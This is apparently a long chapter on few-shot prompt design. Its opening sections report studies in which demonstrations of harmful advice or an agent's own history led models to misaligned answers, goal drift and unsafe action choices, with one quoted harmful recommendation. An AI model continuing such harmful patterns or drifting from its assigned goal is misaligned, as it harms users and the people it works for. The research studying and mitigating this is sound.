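Earlier prompts that caused emergent misalignment exposed the model to harmful text and also had it continue writing as the assistant that had produced the text. Liu and colleagues separated the two by presenting the same eight pieces of harmful advice in different ways. In the demonstration format, each piece was an assistant's response to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a space for the next response. In the document format, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions.

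The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with ten sets of risky financial advice and ten of advice on extreme sports. After each set, the model answered 64 questions, many of them open-ended ones about its values and character. This gave 640 answers for each subject and framing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

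With financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Demonstrations produced more misaligned answers than documents for all 20 sets of examples, but the difference ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports, so the choice of examples mattered a good deal.

Some of the 64 questions were about quick money or physical risk, where a bad answer might show only that the model had stayed on topic. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. The rates hardly changed, at 28.6% against 1.1% for finance and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. The bad behaviour had spread to unrelated questions, though in each subject only about 60% of them showed a difference between the framings.

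One question was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After demonstrations of harmful advice, the model recommended cutting off all communication with friends and family at home. When the same harmful advice came in documents instead, the model said such feelings were normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

### What makes the model continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including their headings and question-and-answer layout. To find out which differences mattered, Liu and colleagues presented the same financial advice in eight ways and collected 128 answers for each.

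| Presentation of the same financial advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents, with a heading | 0% |
| Documents, without a heading | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
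| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

Labelling the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples removed the effect completely, so the layout alone evidently wasn't enough to cause it. This suggests that a prompt can include a bad answer as a warning if it is labelled as one, although the test covered only one set of advice and one model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only if the model reads the text as behaviour to continue.

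The content also has to be harmful. Liu and colleagues wrote safe versions of the documents, each within two words of its harmful counterpart's length, and asked the model to continue in the same manner. None of the model's answers to the 35 unrelated questions was misaligned, compared with 54.3% after the harmful documents in both subjects. So neither the request to continue nor the length of the text could have caused the misaligned answers by itself.

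Ordinary instruction-following can't explain the main experiment, because the plain demonstrations contained no request to continue harmful advice. The paper concedes that a model obeying such a request would also give harmful answers.

A written description of a misaligned character led to misaligned answers more often than examples did. On the original 64 questions, the description produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% for examples in the same experiment. This fits the idea that the examples suggest a character as well as a way of answering financial questions.

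The harmful examples had much less effect when Liu and colleagues put them in the chat history, as if the model had given the advice in earlier turns. Without a request to continue, Gemini's answers were misaligned 4.8% of the time for finance and 1.0% for sports. On the same 35 new questions, demonstrations written out inside a single prompt gave rates of 53 to 68%, depending on the layout and subject. Perhaps a list of examples with an empty space at the end looks more like a pattern to complete, while a chat model's training taught it to treat each new turn as a fresh request. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

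When the prompt included a request to continue, Grok 4.1's answers depended on who seemed to have written the advice. It gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports when the advice was in its own earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time when the advice came from an external tool. Gemini gave misaligned answers about half the time in both cases.

### Which models were affected

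Plain demonstrations had a weaker effect on Grok 4.1. After financial examples, 10.9% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none after documents. Examples stating false beliefs raised the rate to 12.5%. Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect from false beliefs and no clear effect from financial advice.

Liu and colleagues found no effect on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, but they tested these models with only 32 answers per condition. Even if the answers were independent, zero out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of about 9%, which isn't far below Grok's. An effect as large as Gemini's is very unlikely. Several open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent effect, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

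More examples didn't make Gemini worse. With financial advice, the rate was about 40% for two, four or eight examples and fell to 7.8% for 64, as refusals became more common. The simple inference formula predicts a rise, because each example should strengthen the reckless rule. But this test used a single collection of examples, so the fall could be due to the particular examples in the longer prompts. In other settings, long runs of harmful examples can weaken a model's safety training.

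### Checks on the judge and a system message

Because a model judged the answers, Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 of them without knowing which framing had produced each one. A third person settled their six disagreements. The human labels gave misalignment rates of 31.3% after financial demonstrations and 26.3% after sports demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents. The automated judge flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned, and people considered 93% of the answers it flagged misaligned.

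In a second check, one person labelled 80 answers from the later experiments, confirming all 14 that the judge had flagged and finding 20 that it had missed. All 20 came from prompts that asked the model to continue the bad behaviour. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but the published rates for those prompts are probably too low.

A system message (an instruction that a developer places above the user's text) removed the effect in the conditions tested by marking the harmful text as untrusted evidence. In four tests on Gemini, misaligned answers fell from 40.0–56.2% to none out of 105. In a separate check with such messages in place, the model could still find a code that appeared only in the untrusted text.

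All four tests used prompts that explicitly pushed the model to continue the harmful pattern. The message would probably also work against plain demonstrations, which put less pressure on the model, but Liu and colleagues didn't report that test. They also didn't try attacks designed to get around the message. The message changed both how the model should regard the text and which instruction had priority.

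They acknowledge other limits. Demonstrations and documents give the model different tasks, so the main result can't be attributed to one cue. The positive results come mostly from closed models, which their providers can change without notice. The tests of layout and conversation history used only three sets of advice. In an open model, gpt-oss-20B, they found an internal signal that appeared when harmful content was combined with a request to continue, but altering it didn't reliably change the behaviour.

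This study did not test harmless habits, such as the researcher's answering with a copied phrase. Such a habit might spread in the same way from questions about papers to other questions, but that is a guess.

### An agent's own history as demonstrations

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by calling tools or moving through a simulated world. At each step, its prompt contains a record of earlier situations and what it did in them. This record has the same form as a few-shot prompt, but nobody chose the examples or checked that they were good.

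Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested how an agent's past moves affect its performance in a maze. They started the agent from the same position with one of two four-step histories. In one, it had moved directly towards that position (left, left, up, up), and in the other it had gone back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had up to 60 steps to reach the goal. It did much worse after the back-and-forth history, although the available moves and the best route were the same.

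The bad start had a lasting effect even when the agent could see only its last six steps. The original four steps soon dropped out of the prompt, but by then the agent had apparently added similar steps of its own, and it scored 3.1. When the experimenters instead let the history grow to 12 steps and then deleted all but the latest one, the agent scored 32.8.

Clearing the history also raised average scores across eight kinds of task. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history, 64.9 with the last six steps and 68.9 with periodic clearing. GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.6, 66.0 and 71.1 in the same conditions. But clearing removes useful information, and GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on household tasks and web shopping.

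Wan and colleagues call the tendency to imitate earlier responses "conversational inertia". As the history grew, the models attended more to their own earlier responses, especially to words at the same position as the one they were about to write. This resembles copying by induction heads, but Wan and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this attention causes the worse results.

Agents can continue a pattern of mistakes, as well as repeat particular moves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to look up numbers and keep a running total, and errors in the history made further errors more likely. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem, but showing them fewer past turns helped. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the problem too, but it disappeared when models reasoned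 at length before answering.

An agent's history can also affect which goal it pursues. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them messages urging them to consider emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini drifted much from the profit goal. But when other models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, several that had resisted the messages on their own continued its drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The measure probably overstates imitation somewhat, because it also counted failing to sell shares that the earlier agent had bought.

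In another of their tests, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Each model's own earlier actions worked like a set of demonstrations that contradicted the new instruction.

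In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave seventeen models descriptions of three harmful past actions, then had them choose between two safe and two unsafe next steps in 100 scenarios. With a neutral instruction, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe step. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one 76% of the time, or 47% when the options appeared in other orders. It isn't clear how much of this the harmful history caused, because Rodríguez Salgado didn't test a safe history with the neutral instruction.

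Adding an instruction to act consistently with the history raised the unsafe rate to 96% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for Opus 4.7. With the same instruction and three safe past actions, no model exceeded 8%. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the instruction had a large effect only when there was bad behaviour to continue. The results also suggest that GPT-5.5's resistance to examples alone may not hold when the prompt includes such an instruction. But the scenarios were short summaries written by one author, not real agent records, and extended reasoning was turned off wherever the provider allowed it.

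Seeing its past actions can also keep an agent from repeating them. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took 300 histories from coding-style tasks and either kept or removed the agent's latest tool call and its result. Qwen3-8B repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the call and result were kept and 48.8% when they were removed. If the model had treated them only as an example to imitate, keeping them should have made repetition more likely.

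Even with its full history, however, the same model made at least one redundant call in 29.0% of runs. Summarising the history to save space raised that share to 57.3% and lowered the success rate from 31.7% to 25.1%. Wan and colleagues had found the opposite with the same base model, Qwen3-8B, which did better with less history. The tasks may explain the difference. In the tool-use tasks, an agent that loses the record of a completed call may make it again, whereas in the maze the latest position already contains much of what the agent needs, and old moves serve mainly as a pattern to copy.

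## Correcting the pattern with adversarial examples

A prompt writer picks every few-shot example and can add an adversarial one, whereas an agent's history builds up without anyone choosing it. Writing an adversarial example takes a minute or two, but it is harder to notice the unintended pattern and to check that the new example corrected it without worsening answers that were already right.

### The procedure

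1. List what the examples have in common. Count the labels, note their order, and look for words that several inputs share, answers of similar length and answers that repeat the text word for word.
2. For each shared feature, write down the rule a model could learn from it. Then write several conflicting cases for that rule and collect agreeing cases for comparison.
3. Measure accuracy on both kinds of case, once with the prompt and once with no examples.
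4. Add a few of the conflicting cases to the prompt, with correct answers.
5. Test the new prompt on conflicting and ordinary cases that it doesn't contain and that played no part in revising it.
6. If a gap remains, or if ordinary cases have got worse, change the examples and test again.

The researcher's three demonstrations share more than copied answers. The table lists four features, each with an invented conflicting case.

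| Shared feature | Rule a model could learn | Passage and question | Answer the rule gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is a phrase from the passage | Copy the best-matching phrase | We hired nine annotators. Four left before the second round. How many of them worked on the second round? | nine | Five |
| Every question has an answer | Always answer | The second survey went out in March. How many people replied to it? | March | The passage doesn't say. |
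| No answer is longer than six words | Keep answers short | We dropped the oldest recordings because the sound was poor and two speakers had withdrawn consent. Why did they drop them? | The sound was poor | The sound was poor and two speakers had withdrawn consent. |
| Each question repeats a word that stands near the answer | Look where the words match | The old tagger learned from news articles. Its replacement uses podcasts. What does the new tagger learn from? | news articles | podcasts |

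The correct answers to the last two cases are in the passage, so a model that only copies phrases can still get them right. This lets the cases test for short answers and word matching separately from copying. If every test question broke all four rules at once, the researcher could see that the prompt was failing but not why.

She needs more than a few of each. With 40 conflicting cases and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a rise from 45% to 55% could easily be due to chance.

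She also needs a control, because adding a conflicting case makes the prompt both longer and less ambiguous. To test unanswerable examples, Sinha and McDonald recommend comparing them with the same number of answerable ones.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses a control of this kind for image classifiers that had learned to rely on an added patch. Some classifiers received further training on counterexamples, and others on matched images without the patch. Before this training, adding the patch to a test image changed the prediction 33.5% of the time. Counterexamples cut that to about 10%, a reduction 14.6 points larger than the one from matched images. The matched images seem to have helped too, so a comparison with no further training would have overstated the effect of the counterexamples. Because the study used training rather than prompting, its design is more useful here than its numbers.

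### Invented results for the research-paper prompt

Suppose the researcher uses one set of questions while she revises her prompt and keeps another 120 for a final test. The test has 40 agreeing cases and 80 conflicting cases, of which 40 need a comparison or calculation and 40 have no answer in the passage. The gap in this table combines both kinds of conflicting case. The results are invented.

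| Examples in the prompt | Agreeing cases correct | Comparisons and calculations correct | Unanswerable questions correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 17.5 points |
| Three copied answers | 38 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 57.5 points |
| Six copied answers (control) | 38 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 60 points |
| Three copied answers, one comparison, one unanswerable question | 33 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 2.5 points |
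| The same five and one hard answerable question | 37 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 12.5 points |

With her original examples, the model got four more answers right on agreeing cases and 24 fewer right on conflicting ones. Doubling the number of copied answers made no real difference.

Adding the parser comparison and an unanswerable question raised the score on conflicting cases from 30 to 64 out of 80, but the model also got five more agreeing cases wrong. If she had seen the same result while revising, and most of the new errors were needless abstentions, she could have added a question that looks unanswerable but isn't. The passage might be "The team never published its budget for the first two rounds. The third round cost 4,000 euros", with the question "How much did the third round cost?" In the last row, which includes this example, the model gets four more agreeing cases right and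 the same number of conflicting cases.

The five-example prompt has the smaller gap only because it does worse on easy questions, so choosing the prompt with the smallest gap would be a mistake here. But the advantage of the six-example prompt is uncertain. If four questions changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, so she should try more agreeing cases before relying on that advantage.

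### An experiment with overlapping words

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure close to this one in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used sentence pairs from HANS, an existing test set designed to catch models that judge by surface overlap.

In one part of HANS, the second sentence uses only words from the first. For example, "The actor encouraged the lawyer" does not follow from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer". In another part, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, and in a third part, it is a complete clause from the first. The unintended pattern is to always answer that the second sentence follows from the first. Pairs where it does follow are therefore agreeing cases, and the rest are conflicting cases.

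Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with no examples, with ordinary examples (three random pairs from MultiNLI, a general collection), and with examples from the same collection as the test questions. The table gives the model's accuracy in each condition.

| Kind of overlap | Cases | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples from the test's own collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Agreeing | 69.5% | 93.3% | 86.3% |
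| Shared words | Conflicting | 83.8% | 38.7% | 90.3% |
| Unbroken stretch | Agreeing | 58.6% | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| Unbroken stretch | Conflicting | 58.3% | 23.3% | 56.3% |
| Complete clause | Agreeing | 67.5% | 96.7% | 82.3% |
| Complete clause | Conflicting | 40.2% | 9.3% | 35.0% |

Ordinary examples raised accuracy on agreeing cases and sharply lowered it on conflicting ones. For shared words, the gap in accuracy (agreeing minus conflicting) rose from −14.3 points with no examples to 54.6 with ordinary ones. With examples from the test's own collection, the gap was −4.0 points, and accuracy on both kinds of case was higher than with no examples.

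The correction was weaker for the other two kinds of overlap. The gap for complete clauses fell from 87.4 points to 47.3, still well above the 27.3 points without examples. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model performed worse even with these better examples than with none. Their figures support this only for the conflicting cases with an unbroken stretch or a complete clause. On the other eight measures they report, including three tests with added negations, padding and biblical style, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with the examples than without any.

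The ordinary examples may have taught the model to rely on overlap, or they may just have made it more likely to answer that the second sentence follows from the first. The second explanation would also account for better results on agreeing cases and worse results on conflicting ones, as happened with all three kinds of overlap. Testing sentence pairs with little overlap would help separate the two explanations.

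The improvement from the better examples also has several possible causes. Yuan and colleagues drew them at random rather than choosing conflicting cases. Half the pairs in HANS are conflicting, so a random set of three would include no conflicting pair about one time in eight. The examples also showed the model the kind of sentence used in the test, and HANS builds its sentences from a limited set of templates. To find out whether a counter-example corrected the rule, an author should test the model on sentences with a different structure.

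Ordinary examples made six of the eight models worse and two better, and the size of the change varied widely. On conflicting cases with shared words, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.3%, while the largest Llama 2 model's fell from 40.7% to 3.6%. ChatGLM3-6B fell from 41.7% to zero but got every agreeing case right, so it must have answered every time that the second sentence followed from the first. The smallest Llama 2 model improved from 40.0% to 75.3%. Yuan and colleagues tried the better examples only on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

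### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

A prompt can also encourage a model to ignore the passage it is given. If every example passage states a well-known fact, "answer from memory" fits the examples as well as "answer from the passage". *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates these two patterns by using demonstrations whose passages contradict what the model remembers.

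They took passages from Wikipedia and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. For example, one passage about the 2017 Super Bowl half-time show named the performer as Bosco instead of Lady Gaga. The intended task was to answer from the passage, so "Bosco" was correct. They tested text-davinci-003 only on questions it could answer correctly without a passage, so its memorized answer always conflicted with the one in the passage.

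For each question, they chose up to 16 similar demonstrations, either all with original passages or all with altered ones. They measured how often the output contained the remembered answer ($p_o$) and how often it contained the substituted one ($p_s$), and combined the two in a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of zero. The table's last column gives accuracy on the original passages, where memory and passage agree. Those figures appear to come from the same model.

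| Demonstrations | Substituted answer | Remembered answer | Memorisation ratio | Correct on unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% | 92.1% |
| Original passages | 43.3% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 93.2% |
| Altered passages | 86.9% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 93.6% |

Ordinary demonstrations made the model ignore the passage more often, while altered ones nearly stopped it from doing so. If the unaltered passages count as agreeing cases, the gap between agreeing and conflicting cases was 33.1 points with no demonstrations, 49.9 with ordinary ones and 6.7 with altered ones. The altered demonstrations did not visibly hurt performance on unaltered passages, so they narrowed the gap by improving performance on the conflicting cases.

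The effect of ordinary demonstrations varied. With Llama-2-7B-chat, they lowered the memorisation ratio slightly, from 44.6% to 41.1%, while altered ones lowered it to 8.4%. When text-davinci-003 had to identify the relation between two people or things in a text, ordinary demonstrations hardly changed the ratio, and altered ones reduced it only from 22.5% to 14.8%.

Zhou and colleagues also reworded the question, presenting the passage as something Bob had said and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Together with an instruction to read the text, this reduced the memorisation ratio for text-davinci-003 to 9.1% without demonstrations and to 3.0% with altered demonstrations.

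Later work has used the same idea in training. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes a training set that includes passages with false statements, so that a model can't do well by relying on what it learned in earlier training.

Following the text isn't always right, however. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a false statement in the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. Altered demonstrations could plausibly make that problem worse. They suit a system that should report what a document claims, but are a poor choice for one that should notice when the document is wrong.

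### Using failed answers to find examples

An author can't write a conflicting case for a pattern she hasn't thought of. When o3 removed the most frequent colour from the grid puzzles instead of using the grey template, it followed a rule that the puzzle's author may never have considered. The model's errors can suggest rules that a list of shared features would miss.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, used errors to choose examples automatically. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer half of each dataset without examples, then sorted the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. For each new question, they did the following:

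1. They found the most similar question that the model had answered correctly.
2. They found the most similar question that it had answered wrongly.
3. They searched the correctly answered questions for the one most similar to that failure.
4. They put the two correctly answered questions in the prompt as demonstrations.

The wrong answer only helps to find a correct example near a question that is difficult for the model, and it never appears in the prompt. In another version, both demonstrations come from searches that start with failures.

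The table compares these methods with two random examples, and with two correctly answered questions chosen only for their similarity to the new one.

| Dataset | No examples | Two random | Two most similar | One found through a failure | Two found through failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 85.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 87.6% | 83.6% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.3% | 77.7% | 73.1% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
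| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 93.7% | 94.1% | 92.1% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.6% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| StrategyQA | 66.1% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Last letters of words | 41.8% | 76.0% | 67.7% | 76.5% | 83.3% |

Neither of the two versions of Liang and colleagues' approach was best on all seven datasets. Their claim that the approach beat every alternative on all seven is true only if one picks the better version for each dataset. Most of the gains over random examples were small, between 0.2 and 2.3 points, though the gain on joining the last letters of words was 7.3 points.

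Random examples did at least as well as the most similar ones on every dataset. Similar examples may have shared accidental features with the new question, but the experiment didn't test that.

Showing the model a wrong answer with a warning to avoid the mistake never beat choosing two similar correct examples, and scored 71.7% on GSM8K. This supports showing difficult cases with their correct answers rather than with errors.

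The best number of failure-based examples varied too. In prompts with six examples in total, accuracy on AddSub was highest when one was failure-based (90.1%) and fell to 85.1% when all six were. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was highest with six (80.0%) but lowest with five (75.2%), which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

These experiments measured reasoning accuracy and didn't look for unintended patterns. A question can be hard without being a conflicting case, so an author needs to do more than paste the questions the model got wrong into the prompt. She could group the wrong answers by what they have in common, propose a rule that predicts them, and write new cases where that rule gives the wrong answer. If the model gives the wrong answers the rule predicts, she has probably found a pattern. If it makes various other errors, the questions may just be hard.

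Examples may not correct even a known pattern. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3's successor eight unambiguous examples, but these made almost no difference when the labels depended on final punctuation.

### New patterns in the added examples

Counter-examples can also share an unintended pattern. The only comparison in the researcher's revised prompt has an answer beginning with "No", so a model might learn to answer every comparison that way. Adding a second comparison with the answer "Yes, both score 81" would rule that out. The test set should also include comparisons with each answer.

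In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), many correct but unusual examples worsened performance on ordinary test reviews. The researchers started with 32 labelled film reviews and replaced some with negated versions. For instance, they changed "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" that it is, and changed the label from positive to negative.

| Negated reviews among the 32 examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
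|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| 16, in random positions | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 24, in random positions | 88.2% | 94.9% |
| 28, in random positions | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| All 32 | 56.9% | 66.0% |

Replacing the negated reviews with neutral factual sentences did only mild damage, so the loss of useful examples wasn't the only cause. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model treated reversing the apparent sentiment as part of the rule and did the same with ordinary reviews. If so, the model had learned a new unintended pattern from correctly labeled examples.

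Both models lost less than two points when half the examples were replaced. This supports adding a few conflicting cases and keeping the ordinary ones, although the safe proportion surely depends on the task and model. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models' scores hardly changed even when all 32 examples were negated. Results were similar on harder tasks. When the experimenters added distracting facts to all eight examples for the hardest logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% and Gemma-4-31B from 85.9% to 84.6%.

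No position for the unusual examples is generally safe. Llama-2-7B scored 77.6% with 24 negated reviews at the end and 88.2% with them in random positions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.1% with the same number at the end but 83.4% with them at the start. The last answer alone can matter a lot, as Repetitive Algebra shows. A prompt writer can try several orders to check that the result doesn't depend on one of them.

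### Needless abstention

Unanswerable examples are especially likely to over-correct, because a model can reply "the passage doesn't say" to any question. Sinha and McDonald found that, across their 13 models, one such example eliminated about three good answers for every false one. They also provide a way to check whether new abstentions are sensible.

They checked how well the models had answered the questions before the change. Answers to questions that the models later declined had an average F1 of 0.701, close to the 0.745 for questions they continued to answer. If the new example had made the models decline mainly when they would have answered badly, the first score should have been low. The difference between the scores wasn't statistically significant, though the data couldn't rule out a modest tendency to drop weaker answers.

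Sinha and McDonald also separated changes in F1 on questions that a model answered both times from changes on questions that it answered only once. Questions answered only once accounted for all of the 0.0126 fall in average F1 after the unanswerable example.

A correction that one model needs can make another much worse. Zhou and colleagues tested abstention on 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, 50 of which the supplied documents didn't answer. Three randomly chosen demonstrations raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 30.6% to 73.5%, and the model still got every answerable question right.

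For Llama-2-7B-chat, the same change raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 14.3% to 69.4% but lowered it on answerable ones from 88.7% to 56.5%. Overall accuracy still rose, from 55.9% to 62.2%, so someone who looked only at the total would have missed the drop on answerable questions.

Answerable questions with distracting text may help limit this. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses them in training to counter over-abstention. It adds irrelevant or weakly related text to a passage that contains the answer, so that the model can't earn its reward by answering only when the evidence is clean. The budget question in the invented example applies the same idea to a prompt, but this training method doesn't show that one such example would be enough.

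The kind of unanswerable question probably also matters. For the question about gallbladder stones, Sinha and McDonald explained only that the report didn't mention the information. Explaining why the bile-duct stone in that report didn't count might have taught the distinction better. They recommend trying several examples, from near misses to questions about something the text never mentions, each with its own explanation.

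### Counter-examples with wrong answers

Cases that conflict with the unintended pattern are often harder than ordinary ones, so the prompt writer is more likely to mislabel them. On a yes/no task, the wrong label for such a case is the one that fits the pattern, so a mislabelled counter-example supports the pattern it was meant to correct.

A set of examples whose labels are all wrong can mislead recent models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correct examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, while consistently reversed labels lowered it. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested learned reversed labels from examples when the task was about the supplied text.

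A single wrong label should usually do less harm when it is among many correct ones. But if the prompt has only one conflicting example, that example is the main evidence about which rule to follow, so its answer needs checking. Ought's negative demonstrations went wrong in this way because nobody had confirmed that the paragraphs lacked an answer. It would help to have a second person answer each conflicting example without seeing the first answer, and to leave out any example on which the two disagree.

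### Prompts for models that grade or label data

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output or to label training data, and prompts for these tasks need this check more than most. A reader who gets a wrong answer about a paper can check it against the passage, but people may never look at most of a grader's decisions. A bias in the grader also doesn't look like an error, since a grader that has become too lenient makes the graded system look better. If a developer trains a model on the labels, that model can learn the pattern too, and rewriting the grader's examples won't remove it from the trained model.

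In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) measured how the balance of labels in a grader's examples affects its grading. One model answered questions about short videos, and a second, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference and decided whether to accept it. The grader's prompt contained four example decisions, and they varied how many were "yes".

Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The grader saw the same answers in every condition, so any change in its decisions had to come from its examples. The table gives the results for NExT-QA, the dataset with longer answers. In the human labels, 56.5% of its 200 answers are accepted.

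| Example decisions | Accepted by the grader | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| Two yes, two no (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| Two yes, two no (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 73 |

With three "yes" examples, the grader accepted 86.0% of the answers, 29.5 percentage points above the rate in the human labels. On the other dataset, it accepted 83.0%, compared with 63.5% in the human labels. The total number of errors was not unusual, and one of the balanced sets produced more. The skewed examples mainly changed whether the grader wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected answers, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

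The unintended pattern shows up as a gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting cases. If the pattern is to answer "accept", the 113 answers that human labelers accepted are agreeing cases and the other 87 are conflicting cases. With three "yes" examples, the grader was right on 94% of the agreeing cases and 24% of the conflicting ones, a gap of 70 points. With the other sets of examples, the gap was between 6 and 11 points.

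Three "no" examples did not make the grader too strict. Ahmad and colleagues think this is because the grader already tended to accept, so the "yes" examples strengthened that tendency while the "no" examples only cancelled it. They didn't test four "no" examples, which might have been enough to make it too strict.

The evidence that label balance is the cause is good but not conclusive. Only one set had three "yes" examples, and it also had a different mix of question types from the others. A separate test with one example per set also supports this explanation. Sets with a "yes" example gave scores 5.1 points higher than sets with a "no" example on one dataset and 7.4 points higher on the other, but there were only two sets of each kind.

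Even with balanced examples, the grader disagreed with the human labels on about a third or more of the NExT-QA answers. Its acceptance rate looked accurate only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. Comparing acceptance rates is therefore a useful check for leniency but a poor check of individual decisions.

Accuracy also depended on which examples were chosen, not just on their labels. With one example in the prompt, accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random draws. Judged by the best draw alone, adding an example raised the score by 16.1 points, but the average gain over all five draws was 5.9 points and wasn't statistically significant. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging over several draws.

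*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also changed with the order of the grading criteria, the names of the score levels and the choice of reference answer in the grading prompt. These belong on the list of features to vary.

The conflicting cases for a grader are bad answers that resemble the accepted examples and good answers that resemble the rejected ones. Suppose the researcher uses a model to mark the answers to her 120 test questions, and every accepted example in her grading prompt is a phrase from the passage. The grader might accept "81 on news text and 62 on chat logs" for the parser question and reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Her research-paper prompt would seem to have no gap, because the grader would share the pattern she was trying to measure.

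## Instructions, calibration and using fewer examples

Instead of writing new examples, the developer of a grader that accepts too many answers could raise the cut-off for accepting an answer, state the grading rule in words, or delete the existing examples. Someone who controls the model's training could also try to make the model harder to mislead.

Whether to try instructions, calibration or fewer examples depends on what has gone wrong. The model may favour one label whatever the input. It may have learned a pattern that depends on the input, such as copying the phrase that best matches the question. Or the examples may distract it, lowering accuracy without teaching any particular wrong rule.

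| Remedy | Constant lean towards a label | Pattern that depends on the input | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Removes much of it | No effect | No effect |
| Instruction | May reduce it | Works if it outweighs the examples | Probably little effect |
| Fewer or no examples | Removes the part that the examples caused | Removes it if the examples caused it | Removes it |
| Training for resistance | Not tested | Works on patterns similar to those in training | Not tested |

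### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration to correct the label biases they had found in GPT-3. To measure the bias, they kept the instruction and examples, replaced the real question with "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. With one prompt containing a negative and a positive review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, although an input with no content should get 50%.

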